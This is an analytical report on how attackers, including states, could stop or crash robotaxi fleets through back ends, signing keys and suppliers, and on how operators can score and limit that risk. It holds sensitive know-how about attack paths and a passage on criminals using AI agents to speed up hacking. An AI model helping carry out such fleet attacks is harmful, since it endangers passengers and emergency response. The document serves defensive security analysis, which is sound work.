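Companies let phone apps and partner firms use parts of the back end through APIs, interfaces through which one program sends requests to another. In 2022, security researchers used badly secured APIs to get into several manufacturers' internal systems and retrieve location histories from thousands of vehicles, according to *Connected and Exposed* (2025).

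The signing key probably deserves the most attention. Before a company sends out an update, it uses a secret number, the private key, to compute a signature for the file. Each car holds a matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. If anyone alters the file in transit, the check fails and the car rejects the update. But an intruder who has the private key can sign updates that the cars cannot distinguish from the company's. A thief can copy the key and leave the original in place, so the company may not notice.

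An intruder with a stolen signing key also needs a way to deliver the altered software, normally through the back end. An intruder who reaches the system where the company builds its software doesn't need to steal the key, because the company will sign the altered software itself. In 2020, SolarWinds, a Texas maker of network management software, signed and distributed an update in which hackers had hidden code, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. Automotive IQ's *Quantitative Analysis of Vulnerabilities in Cloud-Native OTA Pipelines for Software-Defined Vehicles* places the greatest risk in car updates in the cloud systems that build, sign and distribute software.

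Suppliers can create routes into vehicles that an operator may overlook. A communication module runs its own software, and if its maker can update that software, a second company has a path to every vehicle with the module. *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lists the insecure integration of outside components among the risks that complex software has brought to driverless cars.

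Many cars can share a faulty part that an attacker can't exploit from a distance. At least 2.2 million cars of several brands carry a dealer-installed anti-theft system that let thieves unlock the doors over Bluetooth, according to UC San Diego's *2 Million Cars with Anti-Theft Systems Installed by Dealers*. The seller released a fix in July 2026. Bluetooth works only at short range, so a thief would have had to approach each car. An inventory of parts should therefore record which ones an outsider can reach from a distance.

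Contractors and former staff may already have a working password. In 2010 a used-car dealership in Austin, Texas, had a system that could disable customers' cars remotely, which it used to collect late payments. A dismissed employee logged in to it with a colleague's account and disabled more than 100 cars, which required no knowledge of car electronics.

Most remote assistants can only advise cars, so an attacker may do more damage by cutting cars off from them than by impersonating them. Cutting cars off could have results like those in San Francisco.

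Satellite positioning is unusual because an attacker can disrupt it without access to the company. A transmitter on the ground can drown out the satellites' weak signals (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing). Armies do both near war zones, and civilian ships and airliners in the area lose their positions or receive false ones. Robotaxis that also locate themselves by map should cope, provided their software gives the map priority over the satellite signals. But many mobile networks get their precise time from satellites, so prolonged jamming could also weaken the vehicles' mobile connection.

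To find the elements a fleet shares, an analyst can start by listing every outside party whose messages can change what a car does. For each party, the analyst then counts how many cars would accept the same message, checks whether anyone else has to approve it first, and finds out what the cars do if the messages stop. A small supplier that can update 5,000 cars without anyone else's approval belongs near the top of the list, even if it only supplies the modem.

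### The Jeep demonstration of 2015

In July 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over functions of a Jeep Cherokee from miles away while a Wired reporter drove it on a highway in St. Louis. The reporter had agreed to this but did not know what they would do. The researchers got in over the mobile network through the infotainment system, which runs the radio and navigation, and from there reached the systems that control driving. They cut power to the wheels on the highway and later disabled the brakes in a parking lot. They could also control the steering, but at the time only when the Jeep was in reverse.

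Fiat Chrysler then recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States to install a software fix (Öz, *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected*, 2026). The researchers had attacked only one car, but the mobile network gave them a route to other vehicles with the same system. The carrier, Sprint, blocked that route within its own network. Owners installed the new software from a USB stick or went to a dealer. A robotaxi company today would send the fix wirelessly, through the same kind of connection the researchers had used to get in.

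### What 413 reported flaws can tell an operator

Car software has since spread well beyond the car. Nordqvist's *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services* (2026) describes a study of where reported flaws in this software now lie. Srijita Basu and four colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology published the study in the Software Quality Journal on September 12, 2026. They collected records from January 2022 through September 2024 from the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalog of software flaws, and cross-checked them against other sources. They sorted the resulting 413 flaws by the software affected, by severity and by the stage of development where each mistake arose. They then compared the results with research covering 2010 to 2019, and also applied the earlier study's method to the new records to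 make the comparison fairer.

External applications (apps, websites and cloud services) had the largest share of the flaws, at 36.2%, nearly triple their share in the earlier period. Chips and embedded software accounted for 23.5%, and telematics, the systems that log and transmit a car's data, for 14.8%. The University of Gothenburg's *Your car's weakest spot may not be in the car* presents the growth in external applications as a shift away from the car's own systems. That fairly describes the trend, but almost two thirds of the flaws were still in other categories. *Shifting Gears* (2025), a report from VicOne, which sells automotive security products, put 83% of automotive flaws over a decade in on-board systems. The two findings may well be compatible, since VicOne's figure includes many years in which most reported flaws were in the car.

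These numbers count reported flaws, which are weaknesses that someone found and made public. An attacker still needs the right conditions to use one. About 45% of the 413 had a high severity rating, which describes what a flaw would permit, not whether anyone has exploited it. Only 17 automotive flaws from the study period appeared in the US cybersecurity agency's catalog of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. That catalog probably understates what states do, because intelligence services try to keep their methods out of such lists. The shares also depend on where researchers look. They can test a website without buying a car, so the outside share could rise even if cloud services became no less secure.

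Basu's team separately ran five scanning tools over 20 open-source projects used in automotive software or its development. They found 827 vulnerable libraries (ready-made pieces of code), some of which appeared in more than one project. The sample is small and may not represent the industry. This is still arguably the more useful finding for an operator, because a weakness in a widely used library could affect products from suppliers that have nothing else in common. A weakness in a chip could spread the same way, since several carmakers often buy chips from one manufacturer.

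Most of the 413 flaws arose during coding or, less often, design. gHale quotes Basu as saying that the team was surprised by how basic some of them were, including passwords unchanged since installation. The hackers who shut down the pump controller in Aliquippa had relied on much the same weakness.

### Three services that stopped private cars

Between November 2025 and March 2026, three remote services failed and left private cars unable to start. No one has shown that an attacker broke into the cars themselves in any of these cases.

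The loss of a satellite link immobilized hundreds of Porsches in Russia, though no exact count is available. The Moscow Times' *Hundreds of Porsche Owners in Russia Unable to Start Cars* (2025) describes a jump in service requests on the last Friday of November. A representative of Rolf, Russia's largest dealership group, said someone could have done this deliberately but offered no evidence. According to heise online's *Porsche in Russia*, Porsche replied that the Russian cars had a country-specific version of the system for which it was not responsible, and that other markets had no such problem. Porsche had stopped deliveries to Russia in March 2022, so owners were relying on a remote service in a market the company had largely left.

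The cause of the lost connection is still disputed, but the design fault is clearer. ThaiCERT's *Porsche outage in Russia highlights security risks in connected vehicles* (2025) explains that a module could automatically immobilize the car when it lost its connection. The module was meant to prevent theft, but it could not distinguish a thief blocking the signal from an ordinary outage. Stahie's *Porsche Cars Have Begun Dying in Russia* (2025) reports that some cars stalled on the road.

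On January 26, 2026, an attack brought down the servers of Delta, a Russian company that sells alarm systems for homes, businesses and vehicles. Owners could not unlock their cars or silence alarms, and some could not start their engines, according to local reports that Cimpanu collected in *Cyberattack cripples cars across Russia* (2026). Delta has tens of thousands of customers, but no separate figure for cars is available. Some drivers said their engines had cut out while they were driving, but The Record could not verify those accounts in *Russian security systems firm Delta hit by cyberattack, services disrupted*.

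Delta attributed the attack to an unnamed "hostile foreign state". Nobody has published evidence for this, and The Record could not establish who the attackers were. A foreign state is a plausible suspect because Russia was at war, but Delta also had a reason to prefer that explanation, since its security product had just locked out its customers.

In *Control Plane Under Attack*, Levi (2026), an analyst at the vehicle security firm Upstream, argues that actions such as unlocking and starting a car are often designed to need a server's approval, even when the device in the car can supposedly work alone. Without a safe local override, the owner is stranded as soon as the server becomes unavailable. Levi also points out that a cautious decision during recovery can have the same effect as the attack.

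That is roughly what happened at Intoxalock, an Iowa maker of ignition locks that let a car start only after the driver passes a breath test. American courts and motor vehicle departments require some people caught driving drunk to install one. After what it called a "cyber event" on March 14, 2026, the company paused some of its systems as a precaution. Landes writes in *Cyberattack on Vehicle Breathalyzer System Leaves Drivers Stranded Across the U.S* that criminals overloaded the servers, but the company has not confirmed this, and no one has publicly tied the attack to a state.

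The locks kept working, but they need regular calibration at a service center, in some cases every 25 to 30 days. The service centers could not calibrate them without Intoxalock's central system, so drivers whose deadline passed could not start their cars. Security Boulevard's *Intoxalock Vehicle Breathalyzers Downed by Cyberattack, Leave Drivers Stranded* (2026) reports that an auto shop in Maine had a parking lot full of these cars for at least a week.

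Intoxalock serves about 150,000 drivers in 46 states, and probably only a fraction of them were due for a calibration during the outage, though some headlines came close to presenting them all as victims. *CT drivers caught up in cyberattack on breathalyzer company* (Connecticut Public, 2026) cites the company as saying that it had about 6,000 customers in Connecticut and that 7–10% of them would have needed a calibration in that period, which is 420 to 600 people. If the share was similar elsewhere, 10,500 to 15,000 drivers were due for one nationwide. Fewer than that were stranded, because service centers began granting 10-day extensions in most states on March 18. Intoxalock (2026) announced on its status page on March 22 that its systems had resumed.

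The designers had not planned for a calibration deadline passing while the company was unavailable. During the outage, staff had to build an app for granting extensions and coordinate with state regulators, which took four days.

A car should not always start when it gets no answer. If it did, a thief could defeat an alarm by blocking its signal, and a drunk driver could skip calibrations. A robotaxi company faces a similar choice, since a car that keeps driving without contact is harder to stop after a break-in. But in all three cases the designers seem to have planned for a dishonest user and not for the failure of their own service.

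### How ISO/SAE 21434 turns an attack into a number

No company can fix everything at once, so carmakers rank possible attacks through a threat analysis and risk assessment, the standard procedure for rating attacks by feasibility and impact. The usual reference is ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for vehicle cybersecurity published in 2021. The analysis has six main parts:

1. **Assets.** Analysts list what needs protection and which property matters: that it stays secret, that nobody alters it, or that it remains available.
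2. **Damage scenarios.** They describe the harm to road users if the asset loses that property.
3. **Attack paths.** They trace the steps by which someone could cause the harm.
4. **Feasibility rating.** They rate each path from very low to high, according to how easily an attacker could carry it out.
5. **Impact rating.** They rate the harm from negligible to severe under four headings: safety, money, operation of the vehicle and privacy.
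6. **Risk value.** They combine feasibility and impact into a number from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest).

The company then decides whether to avoid the risk, reduce it, share it (for example, through insurance) or accept it.

Companies may choose how to rate feasibility. An annex to the standard gives example scores for one common method, which adds up points for the effort an attack requires. A total of up to 13 counts as high feasibility, 14 to 19 as medium, 20 to 24 as low, and 25 or more as very low. The method comes from testing how much attack effort security products such as smart cards can withstand.

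An assessment of a robotaxi operator's signing key might go as follows. The asset is the private key, and the property to protect is its secrecy. In the damage scenario, cars accept software that the company never approved, their brakes fail in traffic, and people die, so the safety impact is severe. The attack path runs from an account at the company or a supplier to the system that signs updates, and then through the back end to the cars.

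The table below scores the feasibility of this attack three times. The points are the annex's example values, but the judgments behind them are illustrative, and another analyst could reasonably choose differently. In the column for a state, time and expertise are scored as no obstacle. The last column is for a criminal group, on the assumption that AI agents save it much of both.

| Factor | Standard rating | State | Criminals with AI agents |
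|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Over six months: 19 | 0 | Up to a month: 4 |
| Expertise | Several experts: 8 | 0 | A proficient person: 3 |
| Inside knowledge | Confidential: 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Opportunity for access | Difficult: 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Equipment | Ordinary: 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **44** | **17** | **24** |
| Feasibility | Very low | Medium | Low |
| Risk value for a severe impact | 2 | 4 | 3 |

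### Why a patient attacker breaks the scale

On the standard rating, an attack that could kill people across a whole fleet gets a risk value of 2 out of 5, so a company could easily rank it below a flaw that lets a thief open one car's doors.

An attack that needs more than six months and one expert scores 25 points on time and expertise alone, which is enough to rate its feasibility very low. The best-known car hack would have received this lowest rating, because Miller and Valasek, both experts, spent most of a year on the Jeep.

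The scores make sense for criminals, who want money soon and have easier ways to get it. But an intelligence service pays its experts whether or not they are working on cars, and it may want access for a crisis that is years away. The hackers who broke into SolarWinds had been in its network for more than a year when a customer discovered them.

Setting both time and expertise to zero overcorrects, because states also have a limited number of good hackers and often pick easy targets, as at Aliquippa. If analysts assumed unlimited patience and skill for every attack, most attacks would look feasible and the ranking would be of little use. A sensible compromise is to score every attack twice, once in the usual way and once with both factors at zero, and see which attacks' scores change most. The company has been relying on nobody having the patience to carry out those attacks. The standard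 permits scoring attacks this way, because the scores in its annex are examples, not requirements.

A separate problem is that the impact rating does not count vehicles. An attack that kills one driver gets the top rating, "severe", and so does one that kills people in 1,000 cars. EVITA, a European research project that ended in 2011, used a scale with an extra class for deaths involving multiple vehicles. An operator can add the missing information by noting beside each risk value how many cars the attack could reach.

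The standard also covers only the vehicle's electronics and software, though companies may include their back ends in the analysis. A carmaker could therefore follow the standard without ever rating an attack on the servers that command its cars. The United Nations' vehicle cybersecurity rules, Regulation No. 155, partly close this gap by requiring manufacturers to consider threats to back-end servers.

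### What AI agents do to the rating

AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, reduce the two factors that keep the standard rating low. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using them, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

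The British center described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. Agents have cut the time and expertise an attack takes. They have done less to provide inside knowledge of how a particular company guards its key, or access to a signing system kept off the internet, so the table's last column leaves the points for those unchanged. With a total of 24, the theft moves up one level, to low. One more point would return it to the lowest level, so the result depends heavily on guesses about how much the agents help.

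Agents hardly change the rating of any one attack by a state, since states were not short of time or skill before. But agents could let the same number of experts pursue many more targets, including firms that were previously not worth the effort. A robotaxi company may also have dozens of suppliers and contractors, and an agent can keep testing their accounts until it finds one that nobody closed.

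Carmakers do much of this rating while developing a vehicle, which may then stay on the road for more than ten years. Many cars now in use therefore have feasibility scores based on the assumption that an attacker works at human speed and has to pay human experts.

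## Estimating how likely a fleet-wide attack is and how much harm it does

A city can't tell from a "severe" risk rating how many streets a stopped fleet would block or how many ambulances would arrive late. To estimate these effects, suppose a company runs 1,000 robotaxis in one city from a single back end. At the evening peak, 800 are on the road, 500 of them with passengers, and the other 200 are charging or waiting at depots. At Waymo's staffing ratio, about 23 remote workers would be on duty for the whole fleet.

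The company is invented, but its size is realistic. During the December 2025 power cut in San Francisco, Waymo had 829 cars in the affected part of the city, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

### When stopped cars block a road

One stopped car on a three-lane road is a nuisance, but traffic can go around it. Three stopped cars side by side close the road. Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019), in *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, calculated how often this would happen by chance if hackers disabled many cars at once. They took the hack itself as given and assumed that each disabled car halts wherever it happens to be. Their formula is:

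$$P = 1-\left[1-\left(\frac{s}{L}\right)^{\ell-1}\left(2-\frac{s}{L}\right)^{\ell-1}\right]^{(L\rho)^{\ell}}$$

*P* is the probability that disabled cars block the road completely. *L* is the length of the road, *ℓ* is the number of lanes, and *ρ* is the number of disabled cars per kilometer in each lane. The gap *s* is the smallest center-to-center distance along the road between two stopped cars in neighboring lanes that lets another car squeeze between them. The researchers set it at 14 m, twice the length of road that a car takes up in dense traffic.

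Suppose two cars stop at random points on one kilometer of two-lane road, one in each lane. The chance that they end up within 14 m of each other is 0.014 × 1.986, or about 2.8%. If there are six disabled cars in each lane, there are 6 × 6 = 36 such pairs. The chance that no pair blocks the road is 0.972 to the power of 36, about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of a blockage. (Vivek and colleagues round this to 60%.)

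A third lane makes a blockage much less likely. A blockage now requires a stopped car in the middle lane that is close to a stopped car on each side, and any given set of three cars has only about a 0.08% chance of lining up this way. Even with 216 possible sets, the chance of a blockage falls to about 15%.

The calculation treats the pairs as independent, which is not quite accurate because each car belongs to several pairs. Its results still closely matched the team's traffic simulations and the recorded positions of real drivers. It also shows why such an attack would differ from an ordinary jam, which builds up as more cars arrive. In an attack, the road closes as soon as the cars stop, however light the remaining traffic is.

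In the team's simulations of a three-lane road, traffic stopped completely in about 85% of runs. Thomas, in *When Cyberattacks Bring Traffic to a Halt*, reversed the figure and wrote that traffic halts about 15% of the time. Neither number is a forecast, because the runs ranged from no hacked cars to all cars hacked.

### From one road to Manhattan

The researchers then applied the formula to every street in Manhattan. They marked each street open or blocked at random, according to its probability, and checked which intersections a driver could still reach from which others.

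With up to about 10 disabled cars per kilometer per lane, only small pockets of the city were cut off, and nearly every intersection still had access to a hospital and a fire station. At about 13, the network broke into separate pieces of similar size, and access to emergency services fell sharply. Above 20, almost every road was blocked.

When fewer than about 2,500 cars in total were disabled, more than 95% of the street network stayed open. But the blocked roads could cluster by chance. In one run, 2,500 disabled cars blocked over 70% of the roads in the neighborhood just south of Central Park.

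Accounts of the study give 10%, 20% or 30% as the share of cars that hackers would have to stop. These are shares of different things, and some refer to different degrees of disruption. The 20% figures and one of the 10% figures come from Georgia Tech's *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities* (2019), which does not give the traffic density they are based on. The figures are consistent if rush-hour traffic is about 100 cars per kilometer per lane and midday traffic about 43, so the table uses those densities.

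| Figure | Share of what | Disabled cars per km per lane | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Cars that would fit on the roads bumper to bumper | 13 | The city breaks into pieces |
| 30% | Cars on the road at midday | 13 | The city breaks into pieces |
| 10% | Cars on the road at rush hour | About 10 | Emergency vehicles cannot get through quickly |
| 20% | Cars on the road at midday | About 9 | Emergency vehicles cannot get through quickly |
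| 20% | Cars on the road at rush hour | About 20 | Traffic freezes |

### Which fleets come near the threshold

The example fleet is too small to split Manhattan's street network into disconnected parts. To reach 13 cars per kilometer per lane, all 800 cars on the road would have to stop within about 31 km of two-lane street. Waymo's entire fleet of 4,488 cars exceeds the 2,500 mark but is spread over several cities.

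Honda, Toyota, Ford and General Motors each accounted for around 10% of New York State's registered vehicles. Vivek and colleagues estimated that disabling all of one manufacturer's cars at rush hour would have a more than 40% chance of fragmenting Manhattan's road network, and that disabling two manufacturers' cars would have a more than 95% chance.

This assumes that hackers can reach every car of the brand, which was not true in 2019 and probably still isn't. *Cascading dynamic slowdowns around hacked vehicles*, a follow-up by Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, reported that almost 40% of American vehicles could connect to the internet. If the same share of one brand's cars could connect, an attack on that brand would have stopped about 4% of rush-hour traffic, well short of the threshold. The estimate for a whole brand becomes more realistic as owners scrap older, unconnected cars.

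### What the model leaves out

The model underestimates the harm because it leaves out several effects. It treats roads as either blocked or open, but jams spread from blocked roads to open ones. The follow-up simulated this spread on a grid of one-lane roads, where even a small share of hacked cars caused serious gridlock if they stayed long enough. The original study also left out panic, passengers walking in the road, and attackers who choose where to stop the cars. Peter Yunker, who co-led the study, expects worse results in cities such as Boston or Los Angeles, because Manhattan's grid has more ways around a blockage.

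The assumption that cars stop at random places matters particularly for robotaxis because they gather where customers are. Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis in San Francisco blocked one another. Suppose the example city has 1,600 km of lanes. If the 800 cars are spread evenly, a kilometer of two-lane road has a 0.7% chance of being blocked. If half of them are downtown, on 100 km of lanes, the chance there rises to 36%.

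Other assumptions make the model too pessimistic. It assumes that disabled cars stop in their lanes and that nobody tows them away, whereas robotaxis usually try to pull over. For a single-lane road, the formula gives a 100% chance of blockage if any car in the city is disabled, even if none of the disabled cars is on that road.

The model is therefore a poor guide to what 800 stopped robotaxis would do to a city. Two real stoppages are more useful.

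### Wuhan, March 2026

At least 100 Apollo Go cars stopped in Wuhan, and police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. on March 31, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that the car doors opened, but some passengers called the police because they did not want to step out into heavy traffic. One passenger, stuck on an elevated ring road, told Wang that a 20-minute trip took nearly two hours.

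The share of the fleet that stopped is unclear. Caixin Global's AI-generated summary puts the Wuhan fleet at over 1,000 cars in late 2024, while Bloomberg writes only of "hundreds".

The cause has still not been published. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communication breakdown between the cars and the back end was more likely than a fault in the driving software. A July commentary, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states as fact that the cars lost contact with the cloud and entered their minimal risk condition, but it gives no source. There is no public evidence of an attack, though an attack on the back end could have looked the same from the street.

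Baidu suspended its Wuhan service the day after the outage. In April, three government agencies met officials from cities with robotaxis, and China stopped issuing new permits, according to *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star. Without new permits, companies could not add robotaxis, start new tests or expand to new cities.

The pause also applied to Pony AI and WeRide, whose cars had kept running. Their shares fell about 2% the day Bloomberg reported the pause, and Baidu's fell as much as 3.9%. Regulators had already frozen approvals for several months in late 2024, after residents of Wuhan protested that robotaxis would take taxi drivers' jobs.

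Regulators finished an industry-wide safety review in late June 2026, and some cities resumed issuing permits in July, according to a Bloomberg report in The Star, *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). By August 3, people could order an Apollo Go car in three Wuhan districts, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). The restarted service excluded the busy center, and users in one district waited a long time without getting a car, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Apollo Go changed its user terms that month to list hacking among the known risks that riders accept.

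The carmaker Xpeng has since received a permit to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou, so the pause is over (*China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng*, China Economic Review, 2026).

FintecDaily reports that Apollo Go peaked at 20 trips per car per day in Wuhan. At that rate, the example fleet would lose about 2.4 million trips in a four-month suspension. An operator that estimates only its losses on the evening of the attack will therefore miss most of its own loss, and its competitors may also lose months of growth.

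### San Francisco, December 2025

The power cut in San Francisco affected 130,000 customers at its peak, according to Fortune (2025). It shows more clearly how a stoppage affects emergency services because the city kept records, which SFMTA filed with the state regulator in February 2026.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car out of the way |
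| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a stopped Waymo car; it arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher asks Waymo to remove a car that is blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends service |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about stopped cars |
| Sunday evening | Waymo resumes normal service, according to SiliconANGLE (2025) |

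The nearly 1,600 stoppages occurred among 829 cars, an average of almost two per car. In 96% of cases the car eventually drove on without anyone coming to fetch it.

The city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. They were handling about 40% more emergency calls than usual that day. Stopped Waymo cars also blocked at least seven public transit vehicles, one of them for 41 minutes.

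The city warns that these counts are incomplete because its staff had more urgent work than filling in reports about robotaxis. It also finds it hard to separate the harm done by the cars from the harm done by the blackout. Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dark traffic lights. That explanation is plausible for the gridlock, but less so for the blocked ambulance and fire crews.

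Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency department, complained at a hearing in March that first responders were becoming "default roadside assistance" for the cars (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). Waymo agreed at the hearing that it relied on them too much, but declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA. Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that after a failure like this, regulators should demand proof that a company can handle an earthquake.

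An attack could be much worse than the blackout, even with the same number of cars. An attacker who kept the cars from restarting would leave the example company with 800 to retrieve, compared with just over 60 in San Francisco. If it had 40 crews and each cleared two cars an hour, the work would take ten hours. Gridlock would slow the crews down. The number of crews and their speed are guesses, which any operator can replace with its own figures.

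The model of Manhattan would have predicted almost no citywide effect from 829 cars, perhaps correctly, since the city remained connected. But a single car can still block the particular street an ambulance needs to use.

### Making cars crash

Attackers could also try to make the cars hit something. In *Assessing Cybersecurity Risks and Traffic Impact in Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, Silwal, Gao and colleagues (2026) simulated nine connected cars following one another in a single lane at up to 36 km/h. Each car set its speed using the positions and speeds of up to three cars ahead of it. They then interfered with the fifth car.

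| Attack on the fifth car | Result |
|---|---|
| The cars ahead appear 80 m farther away than they are | It speeds up and hits the fourth car after 53 seconds |
| It detects no cars ahead | It speeds up and hits the fourth car after 43 seconds |
| The cars ahead appear to move at a tenth of their real speed | It slows down; the sixth car reaches the 600 m mark about 4 seconds late |
| It brakes for ten seconds | The sixth car reaches the 600 m mark about 11 seconds late |

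Attacks that made the car speed up caused collisions, while attacks that slowed it down caused only delay. When the researchers attacked three cars at once, two collisions followed, the first within five seconds.

The simulation deliberately modeled a worst case, in which the attacker controlled both the radio messages and the car's own sensors, and the cars had no separate emergency brake. False radio messages alone probably would not fool a robotaxi that checks the road with its own cameras and lidar.

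The finding that slowing a car is harmless also depends on the simulated cars reacting instantly to the car in front. Human drivers take time to react, and in Wuhan some of them ran into the stopped robotaxis. Stopping a fleet can therefore cause crashes, although far fewer than driving it into traffic.

Crashing the example fleet is also harder than taking its back end offline. The attacker would have to get the cars to accept altered driving software or false sensor data, and defeat any independent safeguards. The two attacks should have separate estimates of probability and harm, because a combined estimate usually pairs the likelihood of the easier attack with the death toll of the harder one.

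### What the incident counts can and cannot tell

The vehicle security firm Upstream counted 494 publicly reported cyber incidents in the automotive and mobility industries worldwide in 2025. CTech's *The automotive industry will eventually wake up to cyber attacks* reports that 44% involved ransomware, more than double the share in 2024. Attackers worked remotely in 92% of cases, and 67% of incidents involved telematics and cloud systems. One of the most severe attacks reportedly halted a European carmaker's production for weeks.

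Sceptics can reasonably argue from these figures that a robotaxi company with a limited security budget should prepare for extortion and leave defence against foreign armies to the government. For a global industry, 494 incidents in a year is not many, and criminals carry out most ransomware attacks. CTech describes the industry as under pressure but not in crisis. No state is publicly known to have stopped or crashed a robotaxi fleet, and the researchers who modeled gridlock in Manhattan made no claim about how likely such a hack was. Silverberg, one of them, acknowledged to Thomas that stopping 30% of midday traffic would be difficult.

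The sceptics are probably right about an ordinary year. But the count is a more reliable record of the type of attack than of the attacker. NotPetya, for example, displayed a ransom demand, and on its first day many people thought it was the work of criminals.

More importantly, the number of attacks in peacetime is a poor guide to the number in a war. Hackers disabled Viasat's modems on the day Russia invaded Ukraine, and hackers erased Stryker's computers eleven days after the bombing of Iran began. Counting earlier attacks on satellite modems or makers of hospital beds would not have predicted either event, because each conflict changed what the attackers wanted.

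Yigal Unna, a former head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate, raises a different objection, that vehicles share much of their software and cloud infrastructure. He told CTech that the number of attacks could rise from 494 to 49,000 very quickly. He gave no basis for 49,000, and it is best read as a figure of speech. But his point about shared systems is sound, because incidents with a common cause come in clusters rather than at a steady rate.

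The clean record of robotaxis is also short. Nobody publishes the combined operating time of large city fleets, but 10 to 40 fleet-years is a reasonable guess. If the true chance of a successful state attack were 7% per fleet per year, the chance of seeing none in 40 fleet-years would be about 5%. With only 10 fleet-years, a yearly chance of 26% would also leave about a 5% chance of seeing none. The record therefore rules out only very frequent attacks, and a lower rate could still be high enough to worry a city.

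### Putting a range on the example fleet

An estimate should treat peacetime and wartime separately and show where each number comes from. The table does this for a state-backed attack that stops the example fleet for at least an evening. The first three rows are judgments, and readers who disagree can substitute their own.

| Input or result | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the home state is in open conflict with a capable state in a given year | 5% | 20% |
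| Chance of a successful attack in a year of conflict | 2% | 20% |
| Chance of a successful attack in a year without conflict | 0.1% | 1% |
| **Chance of a successful attack in any given year** | **0.2%** | **5%** |
| **Chance over five years** | **1%** | **22%** |

The high case is 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.01, or just under 5%. The five-year row treats the years as independent, which is a simplification because wars often last longer than a year.

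The second row matters most and has the least evidence behind it. Of the 18 companies Iran threatened on March 31, 2026, only Amazon is known to have suffered an attack soon afterwards, which is about 6%. That falls within the range, but the attack was a physical strike on a company Iran had already hit, and Stryker was not among the 18.

The high figure is about 25 times the low one. The important disagreement is about war, and a middle figure, such as 1%, would hide it. A company that expects its home state to stay at peace can reasonably use the third row alone. Once a conflict starts, the second row applies, and the risk is about 20 times higher.

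An attack that crashes the cars is harder to estimate. Suppose it is between a hundredth and a tenth as likely as one that stops them, and that between one in 100 and one in five of the 800 cars kills one person. The yearly chance of such an attack is then between 0.002% and 0.5%, and the death toll is between 8 and 160. Multiplying the two low figures and the two high figures gives an expected toll of between 0.00016 and 0.8 deaths a year. The high end is about 5,000 times the low end, so no single number can usefully summarize the range. A company should report both ends, say which guesses make the range so wide, and look for evidence that would narrow those guesses, such as a test of whether the cars would accept altered software.

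Stoppages without a known attacker are easier to estimate because they have happened. Two large ones in the same 10 to 40 fleet-years suggest a yearly chance of roughly 5% to 20% for a fleet like this one. Two events are too few for a reliable rate, and Wuhan's cause is unpublished, but the low end of this range is about the same as the high end of the range for state attacks. The example company could therefore justify hiring retrieval crews and answering its emergency hotline even if it thought no foreign government would ever target it.

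## Designing vehicles and fleets to limit an attack

Retrieval crews can only remove cars after they have stopped. How many stop, and where, depends largely on how the company designed the cars and the back end.

### What the back end may tell a car to do

Some of a robotaxi's computers drive it, and others handle its modem, app and passenger screens. In the 2015 Jeep hack, researchers could get from the computers that handled communications to those that controlled the car. A safer design puts a gateway between them, a small computer that passes on only a few types of message, such as a new destination. The driving computer treats each message as a request and checks it against what the sensors detect. Waymo describes a similar design, which shields the car's stored maps and the computers that determine its movements from the wireless connections.

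The company also has to decide which requests a car will accept. Tesla's letter to Senator Markey lists several that its remote staff can send, including reboots and short, slow movements. The table includes limits drawn from the companies' letters and others that any operator could add.

| Request | Why the operator wants it | How the car can limit misuse |
|---|---|---|
| New destination | To assign trips | Accept only places inside the service area |
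| Advice on an unclear scene | To get a hesitant car moving | Reject a path that the sensors show is unsafe |
| Short, slow movement | To clear a stuck car from a lane | Start only from a standstill and cap the speed |
| Reboot | To fix a software fault | Refuse while moving |
| Stop | To halt cars with a dangerous fault | Choose a safe place to stop |

The stop request is the hardest to restrict because an operator needs it in an emergency, but an intruder could use it to halt the whole fleet. The company can require a second employee to approve any stop request that goes to more than, say, 20 cars, and run that check on a separate system. The check delays the stop by a minute or two when the cars really are dangerous.

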